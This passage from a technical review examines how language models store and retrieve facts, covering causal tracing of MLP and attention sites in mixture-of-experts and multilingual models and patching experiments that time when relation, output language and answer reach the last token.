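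For comparison, Sen Sharma and colleagues traced Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Its MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late one. This result supports the original claim because they got it by replacing subjects, the method that almost removed the middle-layer MLP peak in GPT-2 XL when Zhang and Nanda tried it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that left-to-right prediction produces the early site. The end of the name is the first point at which a model can recognise the subject, and recognising it there is useful for predicting everything that follows. This explanation fits the diffusion models poorly. LLaDA can use words on both sides of every token, so it need not recognise the subject at the end of the name, yet *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found its early MLP site in the same place. The site was weaker in LLaDA, with a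 peak 18% to 57% as high as Llama's among facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. Left-to-right prediction may therefore strengthen the early site without being the reason it exists.

### When an MLP layer consists of many experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of the outputs of the k experts that the router picks for the current token:

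output(x) = Σ w(e, x) · E(e, x), summed over the k chosen experts

In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same MLP weights, so finding an MLP layer that restores "Seattle" at least narrows the search to one set of weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so two prompts can depend on the same layer without sharing any experts. A mixture-of-experts model can also fail to produce a fact that its weights contain if the router chooses the wrong experts.

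How often the router chooses an expert is a poor guide to what the expert stores. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the most frequently used experts in Qwen 1.5-MoE for the capital, language and birthplace relations. Expert 59 in layer 20 was used most often for all three, so it probably does something more general than recalling a particular capital.

For the late site, Lu and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing experts that were active for the same prompt. In Qwen3, restoring their selected expert helped the right answer by 0.400 logits more than restoring other active experts did.

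Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, did not use noise. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air the same questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They excluded experts that were active on many questions, then switched off the rest, at most 25 out of roughly 6,000.

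Switching off the experts found for a question turned 48.0% of GLM's correct answers and 35.5% of Qwen3's into wrong ones. Switching off the experts found for a different question did so in only about 7% of cases, so the selected experts were fairly specific to their questions. They were also spread widely across the layers. But the method leaves out the first five or six layers and averages the routing over every token, so it cannot confirm or rule out an early site at the last subject token.

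To test whether the search needed different languages, the researchers repeated it with 11 English wordings of each question from one dataset. Switching off the resulting experts removed 34.5% of GLM's correct answers and 18.2% of Qwen3's, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% when they used translations. In Qwen3, both searches selected about nine experts per question, so the number switched off does not explain that model's gap. English wordings alone can therefore locate some of the experts a fact depends on, but less effectively than translations can.

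Both versions work only for facts that the model sometimes gets wrong. Switching off the selected experts was markedly less effective when the model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the model can retrieve such facts in several ways, which would make the facts it knows best the hardest to locate.

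## Causal tracing in three multilingual models: XGLM, mT5 and EuroLLM

The traces of Qwen, Llama and Mamba all used English prompts, so they show how results vary with the model but not with the prompt's language. Fierro and colleagues varied both, tracing facts in XGLM, mT5 and EuroLLM with prompts in English and ten other languages. The English prompts matter most for interpreting the rest, because they show whether a multilingual model behaves like GPT-2 XL when the language is the same.

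The study has three versions, and its finding about the early MLP site changed twice. In October 2024, the researchers described the site as specific to English-centric models. In February 2025, they reported two early sites in XGLM. In June 2025, they reported the site in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM.

### Choice of models and languages

Fierro and colleagues wanted models trained on highly multilingual data that gave extra weight to languages with little available text. They excluded Llama 2, whose training text is 90% English, and BLOOM, a 46-language model that other researchers had found poor at recalling facts. They also excluded Aya-101, an instruction-tuned version of mT5, because the English models in earlier studies were not instruction-tuned.

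XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models, like GPT-2 XL, while mT5 has an encoder and a decoder. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained from scratch to cover all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. Because EuroLLM was trained from scratch, it could not have inherited an early MLP site from an English-centric model, which makes it a better test than a model adapted from an English one.

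Besides English, the test languages are Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Korean, Japanese, Hebrew, Farsi and Arabic. They differ in script and word order, and word order can change what a trace measures. Arabic, for example, often puts the verb first (roughly "Was born Marie Curie in"), so even in a decoder-only model the hidden state at "Curie" can already contain information about birthplaces. The same peak at the last subject token could therefore reflect somewhat different computations in Arabic and English.

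### The mParaRel facts

The prompts come from mParaRel, a multilingual dataset of facts in several wordings. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, built it from an English collection of 38 relations with an average of 8.6 sentence templates each. A template has slots for a subject and an object, as in "[X] died in [Y]". Five machine-translation systems translated the templates into 45 languages. The researchers kept a translation if at least two systems produced it or if it came from Microsoft's translator, which native speakers had found to be good in several languages. The names of people and places came from Wikidata, a database that labels the same entity in many languages.

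Templates make it easy to ask the same question in 46 languages, but some of the resulting sentences are poor. Fourteen native speakers reviewed 11 of the languages, each looking at a random half of the templates in one language. On average they judged 16% of the templates they saw wrong and corrected another 20%. Deleting the wrong ones removed no errors from the half that a reviewer had not seen. If errors were equally common there, about 9% of the remaining templates in a language with one reviewer are still wrong. A fixed template also can't change to fit the name in its slot. In Turkish, the vowel of a case ending depends on the word before it, so an ending that suits one city may be ungrammatical after another.

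Fierro and colleagues traced only the facts that a model got right, which probably excluded many of the bad sentences. Still, a right answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model knows the fact. When Fierro and Søgaard tested two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, two wordings of the same fact produced the same answer only 43% of the time on average across languages. In Chinese, leaving out the full stop raised mBERT's accuracy from 22% to 27%. Its answers in Japanese looked fairly consistent partly because it kept repeating the same frequent wrong word.

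For the tracing study, Fierro and colleagues added alternative names from Wikidata to the dataset, so that the model could use a different name for the right object. They removed prompts that contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". They kept only subject-object pairs available in every language, so that the Spanish and Russian averages, for example, would be based on the same questions.

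With the decoder-only models, this last rule left too few examples in Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so the researchers waived it for those four. They are the only languages in the study that normally put the verb at the end, which leaves fewer templates with the object last. As a result, the set of questions is least comparable for the languages whose verb placement differs most from English.

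### How many facts each language has

The table shows how many examples the models answered correctly, and what share of all examples that was.

| Language | XGLM, correct | XGLM, share | mT5, correct | mT5, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 43.7% | 1,543 | 40.0% |
| Vietnamese | 1,646 | 40.5% | 993 | 26.5% |
| Spanish | 1,380 | 33.1% | 1,192 | 30.4% |
| Russian | 830 | 20.1% | 683 | 17.9% |
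| Arabic | 811 | 18.1% | 488 | 11.9% |
| Turkish | 418 | 18.3% | 1,058 | 26.2% |
| Ukrainian | 213 | 5.1% | 456 | 11.9% |
| Korean | 116 | 8.0% | 630 | 16.7% |
| Hebrew | 13 | 0.3% | 565 | 13.9% |
| Farsi | 7 | 0.2% | 406 | 10.6% |
| Japanese | 6 | 0.3% | 358 | 8.7% |

Fierro and colleagues print the XGLM figures under a joint heading for XGLM and EuroLLM, but EuroLLM's counts must be different. In a later experiment that paired English prompts with Japanese ones, XGLM had 134 usable pairs and EuroLLM had 895.

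The researchers say they used 500 to 1,000 examples per language, but the table shows fewer than 500 for six of XGLM's eleven languages and four of mT5's. XGLM has only 13 facts for Hebrew, 7 for Farsi and 6 for Japanese. These samples are effectively too small for any comparison involving XGLM, because a single odd fact could greatly change a language's average. Another of the paper's patching experiments needs pairs of prompts with the same subject, and XGLM had no usable pairs for these three languages.

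The Korean average covers 116 facts, compared with 1,812 for English. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the Korean average is about four times as uncertain if Korean facts vary as much as English ones. A sample of 116 could reveal a large peak, but it's weak evidence that the peak lies two layers higher than in English.

Low accuracy also makes lucky guesses a larger share of the "known" facts. Suppose guessing alone gets 2% of prompts right in every language, for example because the model always names the most common continent. That would produce about 83 correct answers in each language, or 5% of XGLM's correct answers in English and 39% in Ukrainian. Saynova and colleagues found that guesses in GPT-2 XL don't produce the middle-layer MLP peak. A weaker early site in Ukrainian could therefore simply mean that the Ukrainian sample contains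 fewer recalled facts.

Requiring every language to cover the same pairs doesn't solve this problem, because each model is traced on the questions it gets right, and those differ between languages. A stricter comparison would trace only the facts that the model gets right in both languages.

mT5 provides much better evidence for Turkish than XGLM does. It isn't limited to templates that end with the object, and it gave 1,058 right answers, more than in any other language except English and Spanish. The drawback is that mT5 is the model least like GPT-2 XL in design.

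### How the researchers traced the models

The procedure largely follows Meng and colleagues, with ten noise samples per prompt, but mT5 needs a slightly different set-up. Its encoder receives the prompt with a special marker in place of the object, and its decoder generates the missing text. If the decoder produces another word first, such as "the" before "Netherlands", the researchers add that word to the decoder's input so that it predicts the object next.

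The main measure in the February and June versions is the logit of the token the model originally predicted. This is simpler than Zhang and Nanda's logit difference, but it also rises when restoring a layer raises the logits of all cities equally, so the early site in these traces might partly reflect such general effects. Meng and colleagues measured the original result in probability, so the size of the effect in GPT-2 XL can't be compared directly with its size in EuroLLM. The logit traces can still show where the MLP layers have their effect in EuroLLM.

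### What changed between the three versions

| Version | Main measure | Window in XGLM | Early MLP site |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | probability | 10 layers | none in XGLM; described as specific to English-centric models |
| February 2025 | logit | 4 layers | two in XGLM |
| June 2025 | logit | 4 layers | present in EuroLLM and mT5, none in XGLM |

The February version also added EuroLLM. XGLM was the only multilingual decoder-only model in the October version, and one such model can't show what multilingual models have in common. The October version's conclusion therefore went well beyond its evidence, even if the XGLM result was correct.

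Both the measure and the window changed between October and February, so either could have made the early sites appear. The window seems the less likely cause. The original ten-layer window covered about 30% of XGLM's depth, so it could easily merge two neighbouring sites into one. But it shouldn't make both disappear, since restoring more layers together usually produces a higher peak.

The measure is a better candidate, because probabilities can miss effects that show up in logits. The choice of measure also changed the results for EuroLLM. Fierro and colleagues give the probability plots for individual languages in an appendix.

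None of this explains why the XGLM result changed between February and June. Both versions measured logits and restored four layers at a time, but the February version reported two early sites and the June version reported none. The researchers may have corrected an error or traced a different sample of facts. They may also have judged similar small bumps in the curve differently, which is easy to do because there is no agreed height at which a bump counts as a site. Until someone independently repeats the trace, the June result for XGLM deserves less confidence than the results for EuroLLM and mT5.

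The June version also calls the early MLP site consistent across models after reporting that XGLM lacks it, so the claim holds for only two of the three models. The abstract of the final paper, published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2025, is more carefully worded. It says that the mechanisms known from English "largely apply to multilingual contexts, with nuances based on language and architecture".

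Broad differences in architecture don't explain why XGLM is the exception. XGLM and EuroLLM are both decoder-only models, yet EuroLLM's results match those of mT5, an encoder-decoder model.

The October claim that multilingual models lack the early MLP site is still easy to find and cite, but the study's authors have since dropped it.

### XGLM lacks the site in English too

XGLM's traces lack the early MLP peak in English as well as in other languages, including Turkish. XGLM therefore differs from GPT-2 XL even when both models process English.

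XGLM therefore lacks the early MLP site because of something about the model, not because the prompts are in other languages. EuroLLM and mT5 are also multilingual, and both show the site for prompts in English and in other languages, so neither a non-English prompt nor multilingual training is enough to remove it.

It's unclear why XGLM differs from the other two models. The number of training languages is not a good explanation, because XGLM covers nearly as many as EuroLLM. Low factual accuracy doesn't seem to explain it either, because XGLM answered 43.7% of the English prompts correctly, slightly more than mT5's 40.0%, though the two models had different sets of templates. The models also differ in size, training text, vocabulary and layer design, and three models are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

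XGLM's MLP layers could still hold facts despite the missing site. The information that restores the answer must come from the subject's tokens, because the noise damages only those tokens and nothing else in the prompt identifies the subject. But the trace finds no group of four adjacent MLP layers whose outputs at the last subject token do much to restore the answer. Recall might be spread across more than four layers, or across several tokens of the name. Early attention might also matter more, as it seems to in Qwen.

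Some of these explanations would be fairly easy to test. The settings in the table above never combine logits with a ten-layer window, the combination most likely to reveal a broad, weak MLP effect. Severing the MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL, would show whether the effect of XGLM's early states depends on those layers. If severing removed most of that effect, XGLM would resemble the Qwen models, in which the MLP layers appeared essential when severed even though they had not stood out in restoration.

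### Why the effect in mT5 covers the whole encoder

In mT5, the MLP effect at the last subject token extends over all the encoder's layers, not just a band of lower and middle ones. "Early" therefore describes it only loosely. If one counts the encoder and decoder as a single sequence of layers, the effect covers roughly the first half, whereas the best MLP window in GPT-2 XL covered only about a fifth of the network.

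mT5's encoder-decoder design may explain this. In a decoder-only model, information about the Space Needle has to move from "le" to the end of the prompt while there are still layers left to process it. MLP outputs added at "le" after that point come too late to help. In mT5, every decoder layer can attend to the encoder's final output, so even an MLP layer near the top of the encoder can add something useful to the subject's vector.

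Because its encoder processes text in both directions, mT5 could also retrieve just Seattle at "le", rather than a collection of facts about the Space Needle. The trace can't show whether it does, so the sites in mT5 and GPT-2 XL may have less in common than their shared name suggests. EuroLLM, like GPT-2 XL, processes text only from left to right, which makes it better evidence than mT5 that the original finding carries over to a multilingual model.

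### Similarity across languages within each model

Within each of the three models, the traces are broadly consistent across languages, and they differ more between models than between languages. The consistency within each model is the study's most useful result on whether the prompt's language matters, because only the prompts change, not the weights.

The evidence is best for mT5, because all eleven languages have at least 358 correctly answered examples and all went through the filter for shared pairs. The similarity extends to languages with different scripts and word orders, so names that look the same in Spanish and English can't fully explain it. For XGLM, the claim rests mainly on English, Vietnamese, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, with some support from Turkish.

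Similar average curves can hide important differences. Two languages could both peak in the lower half of the network while individual facts peaked in different layers, as they did for English facts in GPT-J. Small samples also make small differences harder to detect. One could draw many random samples of 116 facts from the English set and measure how much their peak varies by chance. If the Korean peak fell within that range, there would be no reason to treat Korean as different. A peak outside it would be worth explaining, though lucky guesses or awkward templates could still be the cause.

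### MLP layers at the end of the prompt

All three models also show MLP effects at the late site. When Meng and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL, most of the effect there came from attention, so the late MLP effect could seem specific to multilingual models. Fierro and colleagues list the joint role of MLP and attention layers in producing the final answer among the ways their findings differ from earlier work on English.

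The contrast with English models is weaker than it seems. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* repeated causal tracing with Meng and colleagues' settings and found that the MLP layers also had a weaker but discernible effect at the late site. On average, the effects divided neatly between early MLP layers and late attention layers, but for many individual facts they didn't. This agrees with what *Relation Also Knows* found at the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL.

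Late MLP effects aren't specific to facts either. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* traced prompts that test subject-verb agreement and found that MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at around layer 25. At least some of what MLP layers do near the end of a prompt may therefore be to help choose the next word, whether or not the prompt asks for a fact.

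The late effect might still be larger in multilingual models. To find out, researchers would have to trace GPT-2 XL and EuroLLM on the same English facts, with the same measure (ideally the logit difference) and the same relative window. Near the end of the prompt, a multilingual model also has to select the right language for its answer, and its upper MLP layers may contribute to that. Causal tracing with noise on the subject can't isolate this step, because the clean and corrupted prompts are in the same language. Fierro and colleagues studied it by patching activations between prompts in different languages.

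## When the language of the answer enters factual recall

To complete "La capital de Alemania es", a model has to identify Germany, recognise that the prompt asks for a capital, and write "Berlín" instead of "Berlin". Experiments on the last token of the prompt can time these steps separately. They build on an account of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. (Geva also led the earlier study of MLP layers as key-value memories.)

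### Three steps in English models

According to this account, the lower MLP layers first add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention at the last token picks out the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state.

To observe the first step, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts intermediate hidden states into scores for vocabulary tokens in the way the model normally does only after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in an upper layer of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens for each subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the share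 by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the early MLP site without adding noise to the subject, although the test measures only whether tokens are related to the subject, which does not show that the model has recalled a fact.

The second step, movement between tokens, depends on the attention weights, which each attention head computes by applying the softmax function to a set of scores. Attention knockout sets the last token's scores for chosen tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the last token receives nothing directly from them. The other weights grow to keep the total at one, so a knockout also changes how strongly the last token draws on the remaining tokens. For example, if three tokens had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first would raise the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Information could also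 have moved before the blocked layer. To limit this, Geva and colleagues blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the subject tokens reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were lower in the model. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt before information about the subject. The same pattern held for prompts with different word orders.

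Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found the same order in four newer models by copying the hidden state at the last token from one English prompt into another. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the copied state comes from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the model answers "French", the state carried the relation but not the country. If it answers "Japanese", the state carried the finished answer. The first outcome peaked at 79% to 86% of cases, and at that layer the second occurred in at most 11%. The relation took control 10 to 16 layers before the subject. The gap depends on the threshold for "control" (with a stricter one it shrank to four layers in Llama 3.2 3B), but the order never reversed. The subject's late arrival at the last token does not mean that the model recognizes it late, because copying the state at the subject's own token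 changed the answer in at least 90% of cases from the early layers on.

### Extraction events

For the third step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last token. They counted an extraction event when the top-ranked token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had at least one such event in an attention layer and 31.3% had one in an MLP layer. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the share for attention layers fell to 30.2%.

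At the moment of extraction, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's own hidden state, and the attention output moved it to first place, so attention does more here than copy the top-ranked candidate. The weights of the attention heads may also hold part of the association. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's weights promoted most for one of the subject's tokens. This percentage is rough because the calculation uses the raw embeddings of single tokens instead of the enriched hidden states that the head receives. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the MLP layers hold everything needed to produce "Seattle".

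### The same tests in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5

Fierro and colleagues repeated both tests on the three multilingual models they had traced, blocking about 18% of the layers at a time. In mT5 they blocked cross-attention at the decoder's last token.

In all three models, as in GPT-2 XL, the transfer of subject information to the last token mattered most in the later layers. Relation information did not strictly come before subject information. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject tokens did the most damage in the earlier layers but continued to matter through the final ones. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked twice, once in the early layers and once in the late ones. The researchers suggest that these tokens may supply the relation and the language of the answer at different times. For example, the words "La capital de … es" express the relation and also show that the answer should be in Spanish.

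The extraction events differed more from the English pattern. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers did much of the extraction in most languages, while attention dominated for English prompts. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, with peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22, and the MLP layers were secondary.

The contrast between English and other languages may partly come from the definition of an extraction event, which requires a match with the word that the model finally produces. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.2 3B on prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model answered correctly, the English answer was usually the top prediction by about layer 21 of 28, and MLP layers 22 to 27 did most of the translation into the prompt's language. If XGLM and EuroLLM work similarly, attention may supply "Berlin"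 in a Spanish prompt without this counting as an extraction event. The event would be attributed only to the MLP layer that turns "Berlin" into "Berlín".

Fierro and colleagues checked whether the MLP layers were only passing on what attention had already extracted, and found that for most languages they were not. But they looked for the same final word in the attention output, so they would have missed an answer that attention had extracted in English. Also counting extraction events for the English translation of each answer would show how much of the MLP extraction is retrieval and how much is translation.

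### Copying an English state into a Spanish prompt

To find out when the language arrives, Fierro and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token from an English prompt into the same layer of a prompt in another language. One of their pairs is "France's capital is" and "La capital de Alemania es". The relation is the same, but the subject and the language differ, which allows four informative outputs:

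| Output | Country comes from | Language comes from | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlín | Spanish prompt | Spanish prompt | neither the answer nor the output language |
| Berlin | Spanish prompt | English prompt | the output language, but not yet the answer |
| París | English prompt | Spanish prompt | the answer, but not the output language |
| Paris | English prompt | English prompt | the finished English answer |

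Even when the output is "Berlín", the copied state may already have contained the request for a capital. That request would not change the output, because both prompts ask for a capital. To tell the other outputs apart, the researchers counted only pairs whose answers are spelled differently in the two languages. For Spanish, this rules out a pair with the answer "Asia", for example, because the spelling is the same.

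The output corresponding to "Berlin" was common. Among languages in which the model knew at least 100 facts, it appeared in 16% to 51% of pairs in XGLM, 16% to 76% in EuroLLM and 20% to 38% in mT5. The output corresponding to "París" never exceeded 9% in any model or language. In XGLM's Spanish pairs, the first type of output appeared 197 times and the second 6 times.

So the output language usually reaches the last token before the answer does. When the researchers copied states from XGLM's middle layers (roughly 10 to 20), the probability of the original answer ("Berlín") hardly fell in most languages, and in some it rose. At that depth, the English state contained the relation in a form that the Spanish prompt could use, but it contained no instruction to answer in English.

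These percentages leave many pairs unexplained. Three quarters of XGLM's Spanish pairs never produced "Berlin" at any layer, perhaps because the language and the answer arrived too close together for the experiment to separate them. The pairs also reuse facts. XGLM had 962 Hebrew pairs but knew only 13 Hebrew facts, so the ranges above exclude languages with so few known facts.

### Relation first, language second

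This experiment cannot show at which layer the relation enters the last-token state, because both prompts are about a capital. Fierro and colleagues tested this with two English prompts, copying the last-token state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is". From layer 13 in XGLM, the model began to answer "Berlin", applying the copied relation to the country in the receiving prompt. By layer 22, the copied state contained the answer, "Paris". The corresponding layers in mT5's decoder were 16 and 18.

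In a third experiment, the subject stayed the same while the relation and the language differed. For example, one could copy from "Germany's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Alemania es" ("The official language of Germany is"), which the model normally completes with "alemán". An answer of "Berlín" means that the copying transferred the relation but not the output language, while "German" means the reverse. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

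| Language | XGLM: relation only | XGLM: language only | EuroLLM: relation only | EuroLLM: language only | mT5: relation only | mT5: language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18.0 | 3.7 | 41.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Turkish | 36.4 | 6.0 | 56.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Russian | 64.8 | 4.1 | 61.7 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Arabic | 40.1 | 1.9 | 52.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 |

In the two decoder-only models, the relation clearly tends to come first. "Berlín" on its own would be ambiguous, because a state that already contained Berlin as an answer, without a language attached, would produce it too. But such a state should also have produced "París" in the earlier experiment, and that output was rare. The exceptions were Vietnamese in EuroLLM (4 pairs against 8) and Ukrainian in XGLM (6 against 6). EuroLLM was not trained on Vietnamese, nor XGLM on Ukrainian, and the counts are tiny.

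mT5 rarely produced either outcome, and Fierro and colleagues conclude that its relation and language information arrive at about the same time. They suggest that a decoder-only model benefits from waiting, because the hidden states of earlier tokens continue to develop from layer to layer, whereas every layer of mT5's decoder sees the same finished encoder output. Their own counts hint at a slight order in the opposite direction. In all ten languages, mT5 produced the language-only outcome more often than the relation-only one. The differences are small, but if they are real, the language arrives slightly before the relation in mT5.

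The researchers describe the last-token state as a function vector, a vector that encodes a task and can be applied to any subject in the prompt. Studies of translation also suggest that a task can be separate from its output language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for translating from English into one language and found that it also improved the ranking of correct words in other target languages. *Translation Heads* (2026) describes one vector for the target language and another for equivalence of meaning. In Gemma 3 1B, the vector for French decoded to French words such as "que" and "tout", while the equivalence vector decoded to Russian, Arabic, Thai and Chinese tokens.

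### Does translation follow the opposite order?

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran a similar experiment on translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They used one prompt for translating the German word for "book" into Italian and another for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, and copied the last-token state from the first prompt into the second. When they copied it at any layer from 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 it produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 it produced "libro", Italian for "book".

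The output language was therefore in place before the concept. This result agrees with the factual-recall study better than Dumas and colleagues suggest when they say that study found the opposite order. "Limone" corresponds to "Berlin" in the capital experiment, because in both cases the copied state determines the language and the other prompt supplies the content. In both studies, the language is in place before the answer. In factual recall, the relation comes before the language. The translation experiment could not measure when a separate relation appears, because both prompts asked for a translation.

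Research that places the language last seems to pose a more serious conflict. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to factual questions in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M. In Llama 2, the right answer began to rise at about layer 12, both in English and in the prompt's language. The English version started to fall only at layer 28, while the version in the prompt's language continued to rise. The paper's order is relation, then answer, then language, and Lu and colleagues report much the same for Llama 3.2.

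But these studies measure different events. Patching shows when the last token contains an instruction to answer in Italian, while the logit lens shows when the hidden state resembles the Italian word. A model could receive the instruction at layer 12, retrieve the answer in a form closest to English, and carry out the instruction at layer 28. Both sets of figures include Llama 2 7B, so the 16-layer gap is not just a difference between models, although the tasks differed.

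Evidence from two other tasks fits this division between instruction and execution. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, studied Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. The model retrieves the same concept from the image whatever the question's language. A few attention heads in the late layers then identify that language, and the last MLP layers turn the concept into a word. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) copied MLP outputs between prompts in different languages, using questions that chain two facts together. In the late layers, the copied outputs suppressed the right answer in the receiving prompt's language, as one would expect if the late MLP layers write language-specific words.

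### A layer map from November 2026

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured when language and content emerge in three newer models. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as from Hindi into English and from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the last-token state from the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they also copied states from successful prompts about different sentences. If the control works equally well, the state has supplied only a language or a general task signal, not information about the particular sentence.

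In Gemma 3 4B, states from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The right sentence and a random one worked equally well, each raising the similarity to the English reference translation by 28.5 points. At layer 17 the two separated. Among pairs that shared a target language, the right sentence's state improved the translation by 1.8 points and a random one made it 2.4 points worse. On multiple-choice reading questions, states from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions left it near chance. (This second task times only the content, because the answer is a letter whatever the language.)

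| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

This order partly agrees with the one in factual recall. A signal for English reaches the last token before the content does, just as "Berlin" appears before "Paris", but here the lead is only one layer, and in Llama the transition is gradual. The map can't show whether the relation comes before the language, because all the prompts involve the same task, translation. Qian and Scherrer call the English signal a default. That goes a little beyond the patching result, since the copied states came from prompts whose target language was English. But it fits the English answers that the logit lens shows in the middle layers of Llama models.

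The evidence for the late stage is weaker. The layers in the last column come from attempts to switch between closely related languages (Norwegian and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian), and in Gemma at most 12% of outputs switched. For languages in different scripts, such as Khmer and Chinese, up to 44% switched, mostly at similar depths. The researchers also stress that copying one state at the last token can miss language information that other tokens supply.

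Their map reveals a weakness in the factual-recall experiments, where Fierro and colleagues always copied from English into another language. If English takes effect earlier than most languages, the appearance of "Berlin" may show only when English takes effect, not when output languages do in general. The early switch to Italian in Llama 2 suggests that English is not unique, but Italian would fall into the same group as English in Qian and Scherrer's scheme, that of well-resourced languages in Latin script. Copying from Korean into Spanish prompts, and from Arabic into Russian ones, would better test the general claim.

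### Consequences for the early site

When the Spanish prompt produces "Berlin", the model has applied a request built from English text to a subject it read as "Alemania". The hidden states at "Alemania" must therefore be in a form that the English request can use. This is the main reason to think that subject processing is largely independent of language while extraction is not. It is also consistent with the causal tracing results, which showed similar early sites across languages within each model.

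Dumas and colleagues ran a stricter test at the corresponding position, the last token of the word to be translated. They averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts with five input languages and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model translated the concept into Chinese with a higher probability than when they inserted a state from a single language. If each language had its own incompatible representation of "book", averaging should have produced a useless mixture. The effect recurred in several other models, including Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual. But the concepts were simple, picturable nouns, and a state that represents "book" need not contain any facts. A compatible format also does not show that "Alemania" and "Germany" draw on the same MLP weights.

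If extraction depends on the language but subject processing mostly does not, differences between an English and a Turkish trace of the same model should appear mainly at the late site. Low accuracy in a language would be poor evidence that its early site is weak. In Llama 3.2 3B, Lu and colleagues found that 21.7% of wrong answers came after the model had reached the right answer in English. Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese question about Canada's capital on which Llama 2 reached "Ottawa" internally and then wrote the Chinese for "Toronto". Adding a single vector for the difference between translation prompts and recall prompts raised the share of right English answers that Llama 3.2 correctly converted into the target language from 39.6% to 67.7%. Tracing studies discard such failures because the final answer is wrong, even though much of the recall had succeeded.

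In the other 78.3% of errors, however, the model failed before that point and never reached the right English answer. Part of the problem may be that the model identifies the relation less often outside English. At layer 16, a word for the relation was the top-ranked token at the end of 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Lu and colleagues could not establish whether the subject's enrichment was also weaker outside English, because the logit lens is unreliable in the lower layers, where that step takes place.

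## Traces in larger models and the difficulty of comparing languages

Causal tracing works in the lower layers, where the logit lens is unreliable, so it can show whether a model processes a subject at a similar depth in different languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced facts in four models much larger than XGLM, mT5 and EuroLLM: Aya 23 35B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B. Within each model, the traces looked much the same in English, German, Dutch and French.

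### Capital cities in four models

Every prompt is an unfinished sentence about a country's capital, such as "The capital of Canada is". Schut and colleagues took the facts from an existing English dataset and translated them into the other three languages. They then ran causal traces by adding noise to the country's name and restoring one hidden state at a time.

All four models had two regions with large effects. One was in the middle layers at the country's name, where the model may be identifying the country. The other came later, when the model seems to retrieve the capital. The regions appeared at similar layers in all four languages, and Schut and colleagues conclude that the models store facts in roughly the same parts whatever the language.

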